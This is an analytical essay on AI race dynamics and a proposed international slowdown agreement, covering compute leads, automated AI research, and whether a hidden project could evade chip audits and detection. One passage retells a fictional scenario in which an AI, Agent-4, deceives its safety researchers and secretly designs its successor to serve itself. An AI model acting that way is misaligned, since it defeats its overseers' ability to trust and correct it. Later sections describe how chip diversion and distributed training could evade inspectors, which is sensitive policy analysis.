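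The model also assumes that everyone has equal access to new methods, which is often untrue because leading companies keep their best methods secret. Plan A would make this assumption more realistic by keeping research public, but a hidden project still wouldn't benefit from cheaper chips unless it risked buying some.

### A check against the Chinese lag

If progress depends mainly on compute, effective compute should predict a rival's speed better than benchmark scores do. Two rivals could both be six months behind the leader on benchmarks today, even though one adds chips at the leader's pace and the other has lost access to new chips and improves only through algorithms. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, the first rival will still be six months behind after a year, while the second will be 13 months behind.

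The United States and China provide a rough test. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the 16-to-one American advantage in computing power reported by 80,000 Hours corresponds to a lag of about 12 months, but Chinese models have trailed by six or seven. Copying could explain the difference, since ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers.

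The match may be a coincidence, however. The AI Futures Project's older estimate of the two countries' chip shares, a ratio of five to one, implies a lag of seven months, leaving no difference to attribute to copying. Neither ratio compares individual projects, and the 15-fold growth rate is an assumption. So the check shows that compute gives a lag of about the right size, but an official couldn't use it to determine whether a rival is seven months behind or 12.

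### Do small projects get the same gains?

The table assumes that an efficiency gain is worth as much to a small project as to a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that large projects gain more. They trained small language models with and without certain improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most individual improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains predicts nearly 22-fold.

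They then compared Transformers and LSTMs at increasing sizes. Nearly all of today's language models use the Transformer, which replaced the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend gave an advantage of about 77-fold for the largest models of 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023.

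The design had become more valuable because developers were using it with more compute. Counted this way, the Transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of inventions may therefore come from these two, which became more useful as compute grew.

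This would hurt a hidden project with fixed hardware, which could adopt the Transformer on its first day but would never get the additional gains from scaling up. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that total progress since 2012, at the small scale of their experiments, was less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better data. That is about 1.5-fold a year. At that pace, the hidden project would need roughly 13 years to make up a factor of 200.

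Thirteen years is probably too long an estimate for any serious hidden project, because such a project would work at a far larger scale than these experiments. The largest model had only 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and Epoch AI describes the extrapolation to modern training runs as heroic. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in data or in training after pre-training.

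Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of the recent progress, because capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute grew little. A small project might benefit more easily from better data than from a design that only helps at scale, but it would still have to obtain the data. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on data, and a hidden project that placed similar orders would attract attention.

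Finding new methods may also require scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports on a literature review and small experiments by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab. The team found that the largest advances have historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply discover them at small scale and then scale them up. If sanctioned projects publish their results, a hidden project doesn't have to discover the methods itself. But a method validated on a million chips might be much less useful to a project with 5,000.

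### If someone finds a far better method

Some critics of Plan A expect researchers to find a learning algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. They want to limit both data centres and the publication of AI research. Others reply that most algorithmic progress has depended on scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to overtake projects with far more compute.

A lead in effective compute offers little protection if the critics are right. Suppose a hidden project needs 200 times its present effective compute to reach the danger point, and someone publishes a method that is 50 times more efficient at every scale. The sanctioned project can use the method too, so the ratio of its effective compute to the hidden project's stays the same. But the hidden project now needs only another factor of four, which takes 1.3 years instead of 4.8 if effective compute triples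 each year. If the hidden project discovered the method itself and kept it secret, the ratio would fall as well, and inspectors who had counted all its chips would still overestimate the time they had left.

The Transformer shows that jumps of this size are possible, although estimates of its value vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that it reduced the compute needed about sevenfold (interval 3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold saving, but this applies only after six years of rapidly growing compute. A similar invention would help a hidden project, but if its value also grew with scale, the sanctioned projects would get most of the benefit.

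AI might find new methods much faster than people have. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. If so, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly despite limits on chips.

Whether progress in AI software can keep accelerating depends on the returns to research. The returns equal one if doubling all the research effort ever spent on AI software also doubles its efficiency. Above one, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, and below one, progress slows. Published estimates fall on both sides of one. Epoch AI notes that many of them assume that efficiency triples each year, which may be too low and would make the returns look too small. But they also credit researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs, which would make the returns look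 too large.

Epoch AI's analysis argues that this evidence makes such an explosion less likely, but still gives about a 15 percent chance to something like a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year of automating AI research. At that rate, the hidden project with one two-hundredth of the leader's hardware would reach the leader's present level in five and a half months. It would first need AI capable of taking over the research and enough compute to test that AI's ideas.

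## Leads measured by capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which AI can do something new and important, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. The most important threshold for measuring a lead is automated research, where AI does most of the work of building better AI. Before a project crosses this threshold, a three-month lead amounts to about three months of progress. After it crosses, the project's research speeds up, and it may make years of progress before a rival crosses too.

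Some researchers care less about the size of a lead than about who crosses a capability threshold first. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead could soon "render an opponent blind and defenseless". In *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think that an explosion driven by AI improving its own software would probably concentrate power in one country or company.

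### From assistant to researcher

AI research takes software engineering, such as writing code for experiments, and research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. In a 2026 report on automating AI research, the American think tank IFP finds that AI is improving rapidly at engineering, while the evidence on taste is less clear.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff first used AI as an assistant, having early chatbots generate short pieces of code that they pasted into their own files. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files at a time.

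An automated coder can do all the coding work of an AI company's research programme, while people still decide what to investigate. In *AI 2027*, the first automated coder is Agent-3, built by the fictional American company OpenBrain. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, because the company still needs good ideas and enough chips to test them.

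The last step is AI that runs the research without human researchers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, define it as AI that can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs thinking 30 times faster than a person. OpenBrain's version, Agent-4, speeds up algorithmic progress about 50-fold.

These speed-ups are progress multipliers, which measure how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. They usually cover only progress in algorithms. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more compute. If algorithms improve four times faster while compute grows as before, total progress is 2.5 times faster (half of four plus half of one), which they round down to about double.

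### How three months become 30

Suppose a leader automates its research on 1 January and a follower does so on 1 April. When the follower crosses, the leader's advantage, counted in months of progress at the old speed, is

lead = head start × progress multiplier

If the leader's research runs ten times faster after it crosses the threshold, the leader is 30 months ahead by April. If the research runs twice as fast, the leader is six months ahead. If those multipliers apply only to algorithms, total progress speeds up 5.5-fold or 1.5-fold, and the leads shrink to 16.5 months and 4.5 months.

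Whether the lead then grows depends on how much the follower's research speeds up. If it also becomes ten times faster, the lead stays at 30 months of old-speed progress, which is still three months on the calendar. If the follower has fewer chips and speeds up only fivefold, the lead grows by five months of old-speed progress every calendar month.

A large multiplier also leaves the authorities less time. Suppose the danger point is 30 months past the threshold at the old rate of progress. A follower that crosses the threshold in April reaches the danger point in 15 months if its research runs twice as fast, but in three months if it runs ten times as fast. In the second case, the leader would have only until July to find and stop the follower, despite being 30 months ahead.

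Leaks can remove most of the lead. The table uses a tenfold multiplier for the leader and shows each project's progress past the threshold on 1 April, in months at the old speed.

| What leaks | Leader | Follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Model weights on 1 February; the follower then runs at 5 times the old speed | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| All new methods, one month late | 30 | up to 20 | at least 10 |
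| Model weights on 1 April | 30 | 30 | 0 |

A later theft gains the thief more, because the stolen model contains more of the leader's work. Besides catching up, the thief can use the model to do research faster. In *AI 2027*, China could speed up its research by nearly half just by stealing Agent-1, an early assistant.

Leaked methods help the follower less than the table's upper limit suggests, because it still has to train a model with them. Publishing research, as Plan A proposes, would remove even the one-month delay. The leader would keep its advantage in chips and trained models, but a hidden project would have access to much of what the leader's automated researchers discovered.

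### Whether the speed-up continues

The example assumes that the multiplier jumps once and then stays the same. It could keep rising, because better AI does better research, or fall as discoveries become harder to make. Davidson and Houlden model this feedback for a company that has fully automated its research and gets no more chips.

The result depends mainly on the returns to research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In their model,

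time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The number p is lower when extra researchers get in one another's way or run short of chips for experiments. Under their median assumptions, p is 0.3. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. At 3.6, each takes 14 percent less, and at 0.4, each takes 37 percent more.

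The estimate of r starts at 1.4, the figure for image-recognition software. It doubles because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, then rises to 4 with improvements made after pre-training. It falls to 1.7 because the company in the model has a fixed supply of chips, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and omitting either upward adjustment would put the final figure below that. Whether progress accelerates at all therefore depends on judgements that nobody has been able to test directly.

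The initial speed-up matters more at the median. Thirty AIs for every researcher, each thinking 30 times faster, provide 900 times as much labour, but they share the same chips. Davidson and Houlden's simple formula gives labour and experimental compute equal weight:

speed-up = 30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 15

The first factor is smaller because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, whereas faster thinking doesn't cause duplication. AI researchers' answers in interviews led to estimates of 10, 21 and 28, depending on the question. The estimate of 21 is based on their view that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their own progress by 40 percent. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI may already have made the easiest improvements.

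They give about a 60 percent chance that automated research would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress at least ten. They put the chances of the same amounts of progress in four months at about 40 and 10 percent. A year of progress here means total AI progress at recent rates. They attribute half of that progress to software, so a company would need six years of software progress to match three years of total progress.

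On these assumptions, a three-month head start is less valuable than the tenfold example suggests. At the median speed-up of 8, the leader makes 24 months of software progress in three months, equivalent to a year of total progress. At a speed-up of 32, it makes the equivalent of four years of total progress. At a speed-up of 2, it makes the equivalent of only three months, the same as it would have made before automation with a growing supply of chips. More chips would raise all these figures.

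The lead could also hit a limit. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden assume that software can become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before it reaches fundamental limits, a range they describe as especially speculative. When the paper was discussed on LessWrong, one of them agreed that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Erdil and Barnett (2025), by contrast, doubt that an explosion would make software more than about ten times as efficient. If they are right, the leader gains only about ten months of software progress at the recent pace, however large its multiplier is.

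### The American lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* shows how such a lead might develop between rivals that know about each other. OpenBrain competes with DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company that becomes the centre of a national project. In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, which has tripled OpenBrain's rate of algorithmic progress. A spy keeps passing secrets to Beijing for several months.

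| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's lag | Lag × multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.5 | about 6 months | 9 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 2 months | 50 months |
| November 2027 | 50 (in September) | 3 months | 150 months |

The theft and the spying help China catch up in calendar time, but it falls much further behind when the gap is measured by how long the same algorithmic progress would have taken at the old speed. The last column is only a rough guide to this gap because the multiplier changes during each lag, but the gap clearly grows.

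DeepCent's AI gives it a multiplier of 10 in August, compared with OpenBrain's 25, mainly because a chip shortage leaves DeepCent with only about half of OpenBrain's compute. OpenBrain has also stopped most of the leaks by then, so China now has to train its own models.

The American lead doesn't stop DeepCent. After the theft, the president orders cyberattacks on it, but China has already moved much of its compute to a heavily secured site with no outside connections, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. The United States doesn't have to search for DeepCent, as it would for a hidden project. Officials draw up plans to bomb Chinese data centres but consider this too extreme.

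The lead also does not give OpenBrain enough time to pause. In September its safety researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them and ask the company to stop using it. In October a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to continue, fearing that a pause would let DeepCent, which is two months behind, take the lead. On the August figures, a lead worth 50 months of progress at the old speed would last only five months against a rival moving ten times as fast. The committee also overestimates the lead's value to OpenBrain, because Agent-4 is secretly designing its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

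By November the lead has made China's leader desperate for a mutual slowdown, and he offers unprecedented concessions, partly because he fears that advanced AI would let the United States overthrow his government. OpenBrain's executives argue to the US president that they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he agrees.

The scenario is fictional, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe much of it as guesswork. Davidson and Houlden calculate very roughly that their model gives a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the scenario's median forecast, so the scenario is at the fast end of their range.

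### How much research AI does now

Anthropic estimates in its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, that its AI, Claude, led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. The company has found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

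The two findings are compatible. If the index measured working time, and Claude did its 26 percent instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports a similar bottleneck at Anthropic, where people struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Most estimates of the present multiplier come from the people using the AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues collected several in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Technical workers surveyed by METR reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported roughly a fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean better models. Cunningham and colleagues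 find the size of the gains hard to interpret, but the trend is clearly upwards.

Tests of AI models on whole research problems give mixed results. IFP reports that on one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent and two human researchers improved it by 23 percent, with five to seven days each. METR had six models try to speed up a small language model's training, which people had already made 33 times faster. But The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models made only small contributions, even with budgets of up to $10,000. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent improvement.

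*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that helps pick apples, because many observers think AI still takes only the low-hanging fruit. Such an AI could produce a burst of improvements when a company first uses it, and then progress could slow down. An outside observer might mistake the burst for the start of an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues also try to calculate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI alone speeds up progress, without more human researchers or chips. It requires

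return to research × productivity gain per ECI point × ECI points per step in efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is 1. One step in efficiency is a 2.7-fold improvement, which adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the gains from one step to total at least 1, each point must raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9 percent per point, which gives a total of about 0.6.

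On these numbers, the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, but that conclusion is sensitive to the estimates. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the return to research is 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7 percent, which AI would already have passed. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the requirement again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues assume that this share is still small, because no company publishes it.

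They also think the 9 percent figure has been rising. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. In a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in capabilities as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own tests suggest its Mythos models are above the earlier trend.

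### Where the threshold lies

The worked example has a clear crossing date, but a real project may not, because AI could speed up research gradually as it takes over more tasks. Suppose both projects already work five times faster than people alone when the leader crosses the threshold, and the leader then speeds up to ten times. Its three-month head start was already worth 15 months of progress at the speed of people alone, so crossing only doubles the lead, compared with a tenfold increase in the original example. Crossing first still helps, but much of the lead would already exist by then.

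Full automation and acceleration may also happen at different times. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that feedback need not become self-amplifying at any particular level of capability. Self-amplifying feedback can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid without it. IFP thinks fully automated research might only continue the current trend, because each further improvement takes more work.

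Crossing a capability threshold might also produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes 100 times more efficient, the other still needs as much compute as before, so training becomes less than twice as efficient overall. The leader would get a quick gain and then have to wait for progress on the other process.

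Even a lasting acceleration might be narrow. AI could become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without improving as much at messier work. A sanctioned project might then be years ahead in AI research but little better at analysing intelligence about a hidden project. A hidden project that had automated its research might also still be some way from the danger point.

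Outsiders have few ways to check who has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. A company might exaggerate its progress to impress investors or understate it to avoid regulation. Inspectors at an authorized project could ask for records of how its research compute is used, but a hidden project wouldn't provide any.

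### When an agreement stops the leader

An agreement can prevent sanctioned projects from gaining this kind of lead. If it caps capabilities below the level needed to automate research, those projects never get the resulting speed-up, however far ahead they were when they signed, but a hidden project can still cross that threshold.

Suppose the sanctioned projects stop just short of the threshold on 1 January, and a hidden project three months behind them crosses it on 1 April. If the hidden project's research then runs twice as fast, by 1 July it will have made six months of progress past the threshold, measured at the old speed, or 30 months if its research runs ten times as fast. A small project would probably speed up less, because it has fewer chips for running AI researchers and testing their ideas. The sanctioned projects could cross the threshold almost immediately if governments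 let them, but the governments would first have to learn that somebody had cheated.

If the ceiling is above the threshold, as it might be when an agreement starts after the automated coder is developed, sanctioned projects can automate their research but can't advance past the ceiling, which limits their lead. If the ceiling is 12 months of old-speed progress past the threshold, a leader working ten times faster reaches it in about five weeks. A hidden project that crosses the threshold three months after the leader is then 12 months behind, and the gap shrinks from there. Without the agreement, the same head start would have been worth 30 months.

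## How fast a hidden project could advance and how soon it would be found

A hidden project that keeps working while everyone else stops at a capability ceiling is a threat only if it gets far enough before somebody finds it. The AI Futures Project examined this risk in a supplement to Plan A on covert projects. It estimated that a hidden Chinese project would probably need more than a decade to reach superintelligence and would have less than a one-in-ten chance of getting there undetected. Critics have questioned most of the assumptions behind these figures, and the people who wrote Plan A do not fully agree about them.

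### How many chips a government could hide

Plan A's estimate begins a year before the deal takes effect, when China expects an agreement and starts diverting chips while there are still no foreign inspectors in its factories or data centres. Plan A assumes that China does this competently and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could then hold back between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. One author thinks a hidden American project could probably get a similar share, though the team has studied that case less closely.

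Several other figures look inconsistent at first. The table converts them all to the same basis, a world total of 200 million H100e, the scenario's figure for the start of 2029.

| Figure | Hidden chips (H100e) | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80 percent interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Hidden project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median, given as a share | 1 million | 0.5% |
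| Median, given as a number of chips | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Top of the 80 percent interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 3 million | 1.5% |

The two medians agree if the world total is 300 million. That is plausible, because the share refers to the start of the deal and the world's stock of chips would keep growing during 2029. The last figure is what remains if the authorities trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, as Astral Codex Ten reports. It applies to a country that cheats as much as it can.

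The hidden project in the scenario has only a third of the median estimate of 1.5 million chips. One author notes that this estimate does not yet account for detection, so a project that took that many chips might not keep them for long. The difference matters less than it seems, because if algorithms become three times as efficient every year, having three times as many chips saves a hidden project one year.

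ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China now has about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of roughly 20 million worldwide. If China had the same share when a deal began, it would have to hide about one in 28 of its chips to hide 0.5 percent of the world's supply, and one in ten to reach the top of the interval. China could not hide its entire supply, because the total includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely through cloud services, and many of those may be in other countries.

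### What smugglers have already managed

Smuggling is the closest thing to a real test of chip diversion. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025. That is between 1.5 and 8 percent of 20 million, so even the low estimate is slightly above the top of Plan A's interval.

Smugglers had an easier task than a hidden project would have. They needed to get the chips past export controls only once, and their customers could then install them in ordinary Chinese data centres. Under Plan A, foreign auditors would keep looking for the chips after they arrived. It is reasonable to expect a lower rate of loss as a result, but nobody has yet shown that inspectors could achieve it.

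The two ends of Epoch AI's range are also worryingly far apart. They differ by 1.3 million H100e, more than twice the size of the hidden project in the scenario. ChinaTalk attributes most of China's supply to domestic chips and cloud access, which fits the lower half of the range better, but that would not be enough for an inspector who had to account for every chip.

China might not need smugglers, because it makes AI chips itself. A Chinese factory could overstate how many chips failed their tests and send the unreported working ones to an unlisted building. Auditors could catch this later by comparing the factory's purchases of silicon wafers with its declared output. But there would be no auditors in the year before a deal, and the factory could use that time to prepare its records for later audits.

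### Why the project would be slow

A project with 500,000 H100e is large by the standards of some proposed treaties. At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, it would reach the 10^24-operation limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a training run in less than an hour and a half. Plan A nevertheless predicts that the project would be slow, because by 2029 normal progress at the frontier would depend on far more hardware.

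In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e are used for AI research. The hidden project has a two-hundredth as much research compute, so it could run only about a two-hundredth as many experiments of a given size, and its AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the conclusion that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones.

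A hidden project's stock of chips would barely grow. Once auditors are in the factories, new chips go to licensed data centres, while the project's existing chips gradually fail. One critic of the plan believes most chips break after about five years of use. If so, a project that needed ten years would lose most of its chips about halfway through, unless it found replacements or used its original chips sparingly.

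The hidden project's remaining way to advance is through better algorithms, which it could simply read about under Plan A. Where companies do improve their software, Plan A would have regulators steer them towards advances that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of practice tasks or methods that only work at a large scale. A new model design is easier to copy because a few pages can describe it.

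One of the authors has estimated how much of the sanctioned projects' progress a hidden project could use under three levels of secrecy, assuming that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and the other half from training compute:

leaked progress = ½ × share of algorithms and data leaked + ½ × share of model weights leaked

| Policy | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked |
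|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish all their research | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Isolated auditors release agreed safety information | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Isolated auditors release almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

(The author's own table labels the first column as the share defended, but the totals only work if it is the share leaked.)

If the sanctioned projects take five years to reach the ceiling, a hidden project that relied entirely on leaks would take about 13 years under the first policy and 21 under the second. Plan A chooses the first policy even though it speeds up a hidden project, arguing that regulators will make better decisions if outside researchers can examine everything.

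### Ten years to do one year's work

The most direct objection to the estimate came from a reader who compared two branches of the scenario. In the branch where everyone races, superintelligence arrives in 2031. In Plan A, the agreement is fully in place in 2030, so the world stops about a year short of superintelligence. Yet the hidden project doesn't reach the level of top human experts until about 2043, or superintelligence until about 2044. The reader asked why it should need more than ten years to do one year of work, especially when companies are publishing almost every algorithmic insight.

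The reader also asked why the hidden project seems to start with AI well below the level of top experts, when AI at that level is mainstream by the mid-2030s. A project starting from there would presumably have only a little further to go. China would also be unlikely to accept a deal that froze its models a year behind America's. It would demand parity, or at least the right to catch up, and the United States would then have lost its whole lead by the time the pause ended.

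One author replied that the hidden project is slow because computing power is a key driver of progress, citing figures of 500,000 and 200 million H100e. Some algorithms would leak, which is one of the main reasons the plan relies on chips for growth. The author expects better verification technology to make the authorities very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists. Even without that technology, a project of this size would very probably be found, though the team is less sure of this.

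A rough calculation shows that the two sides can both be right about the time, depending on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose the effective compute of leading companies grows 15-fold a year and they are one year from superintelligence. The hidden project needs the same 15-fold increase but has only a two-hundredth of the chips, so its algorithms must become 3,000 times as efficient. That takes 7.3 years if efficiency triples every year and 3.5 years if it grows tenfold every year.

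In the last year of a race, however, AI would be doing much of the research, and companies might fit three years of ordinary progress into 12 months. The hidden project would then need a 675,000-fold improvement, which would take 12 years at the slower rate and just under six at the faster one. Both figures ignore help from the project's own AI, which would shorten them. "More than a decade" is therefore a reasonable estimate if regulators hold down the pace of published algorithmic progress, but it could be too high by a factor of two if they don't.

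One critic doubts that regulators would notice an algorithmic advance in time. In the critic's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset that made its AI more pleasant to use, and India's lenient regulator apparently approves it. Academics notice that the AI also seems subtly smarter, although standard benchmarks don't show it. They write to the American regulator, but say the paper is too general for them to fully reconstruct what the company did. The American regulator is also handling complaints that a European AI is biased, that a Brazilian one is too persuasive, and that a computing cluster in the ocean is harming fish. An office that busy could easily miss the advance, or recognise it only after other developers had begun to copy it.

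The authors' reply also doesn't fully address the last stage of development. In the scenario, the hidden project spends most of its time reaching the level of top human experts and then needs only about another year. If a spy copied a sanctioned model at the ceiling in 2036, the project would save most of that time. The last stage would probably take longer than a year, because the project would have seven fewer years of published research to draw on, but the project might still finish long before 2044. The table of leaks puts the loss of model weights at 10 percent under the policy Plan A prefers. The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on guards and computer security at the sanctioned data centres about as much as on counting chips.

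Another reader questioned whether hardware is the real obstacle. One common but very uncertain estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, about as many as one H100. On that estimate, the median hidden project could match the computation of at least 1.5 million brains, but it lacks a learning method as efficient as the brain's. An author answered that this is an argument for Plan A, which allows chips to multiply but holds algorithms back. That is fair as long as nobody publishes such a method, but if somebody did, 1.5 million H100e might be enough.

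### Starting before or after the automated coder

The estimate depends heavily on when the agreement begins. In *Plan A*, a post about questions that the scenario leaves open, Larsen (2026) says that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain very uncertain. The scenario's deal starts a year before the automated coder arrives. In a reply to a reader, Larsen said he thinks things look very good in that case, and even better if the deal starts much earlier. He would worry much more about hidden projects if it started when the automated coder arrives or later.

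There are two reasons for this. A project that starts with an automated coder has less progress left to make, and its AI can do much of the work. A project that starts later can also divert more chips while taking the same share of the world's supply. Half a percent of today's roughly 20 million H100e is 100,000, while half a percent of the scenario's 200 million is a million.

This is a problem for the plan's timetable. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, but in the scenario the infrastructure for the deal isn't ready until 2030. If he is right and governments kept to the scenario's schedule, the agreement would begin in the conditions that worry Larsen. Larsen also thinks governments will be readier to act later, once AI has changed the world more, so the politically easiest time to sign may also be the most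 dangerous.

### The chance of staying hidden long enough

A covert project has to stay undetected and progress fast enough to win. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10 percent in this scenario, and concludes that China would not find it worth trying.

The two conditions are connected because a slower project has to stay hidden for longer. The table shows how likely a project is to remain hidden for three, six or 12 years if the authorities have the same chance of finding it each year.

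| Chance of discovery each year | Hidden after 3 years | After 6 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 20% | 51% | 26% | 7% |

If the project needs 12 years, a 20 percent chance of discovery each year is enough to bring its chance of finishing undetected below 10 percent. If it needs only six, the yearly chance of discovery has to be about 32 percent. Underestimating algorithmic progress would therefore also make the detection estimate too optimistic, even if inspectors worked as well as expected.

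Another of the plan's authors gives a much more worrying estimate, putting the overall risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20 percent. This outcome is broader because it includes projects that the authorities find too late. But the estimate also allows for the possibility that nobody tries, which the author thinks may be likely. If there were an even chance of an attempt, the estimate would mean that an attempt had a 40 percent chance of getting that far.

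China might run a hidden project even if it were unlikely to win. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so signing the deal and cheating on it would benefit China whatever happened to the hidden project. One author estimates that a slowdown agreement has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, and a government that believed this might also hide some chips as insurance.

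Some critics think that fear strong enough to make governments sign an agreement would also keep them from cheating. Others reply that fear would lead the two countries to agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it a little.

### Following the chips

Whichever of these arguments is right, inspectors have to prepare for a cheat, and their most basic method is to account for every chip:

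missing chips = chips made − chips in licensed data centres − chips known to be scrapped

The chip companies' sales records already contain much of this information, but inspectors would need a very precise total. If the world had 200 million H100e, their total would have to be right to within 0.25 percent to rule out a hidden stock of 500,000. If the world's stock grew to two billion, an error of 0.025 percent would be enough to conceal the same project. Auditors in the factories could count new chips reliably from the first day of a deal, so most of the uncertainty would be about chips sold before the deal.

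Future chips could also be built so that their location can be checked remotely. A chip would answer a coded message from a server at a known location, and the delay would show the maximum distance between them. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, so an owner who extracted the key could have another machine answer from a location that would not raise suspicion. Chips built without this feature, or disconnected by their owner, would not answer.

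### Looking for the building

A data centre needs electricity and gives off heat. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that including its share of the servers and cooling, so 500,000 of them would need around 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. Satellites can photograph such a site during construction, and its power lines are hard to disguise. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same amount of computing would need considerably less power by 2030.

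The cheat could also divide the project among many buildings. Five hundred sites with 1,000 H100s each would need about 1.4 megawatts apiece, which is not unusual for a factory or a large office block. Chips that train one model normally exchange results constantly, so they used to have to be close together. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then combine its changes with those from the other sites.

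The sites can work together over an ordinary connection. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A line that carries one gigabit a second can send it in about 27 minutes, which is fast enough if the sites exchange results a few times a day. Less frequent exchanges make training less efficient, and each site needs either enough memory to work on the whole model or a faster connection to other sites that share it. Dividing the project therefore slows it somewhat, but avoids the need for one large building that a satellite could find.

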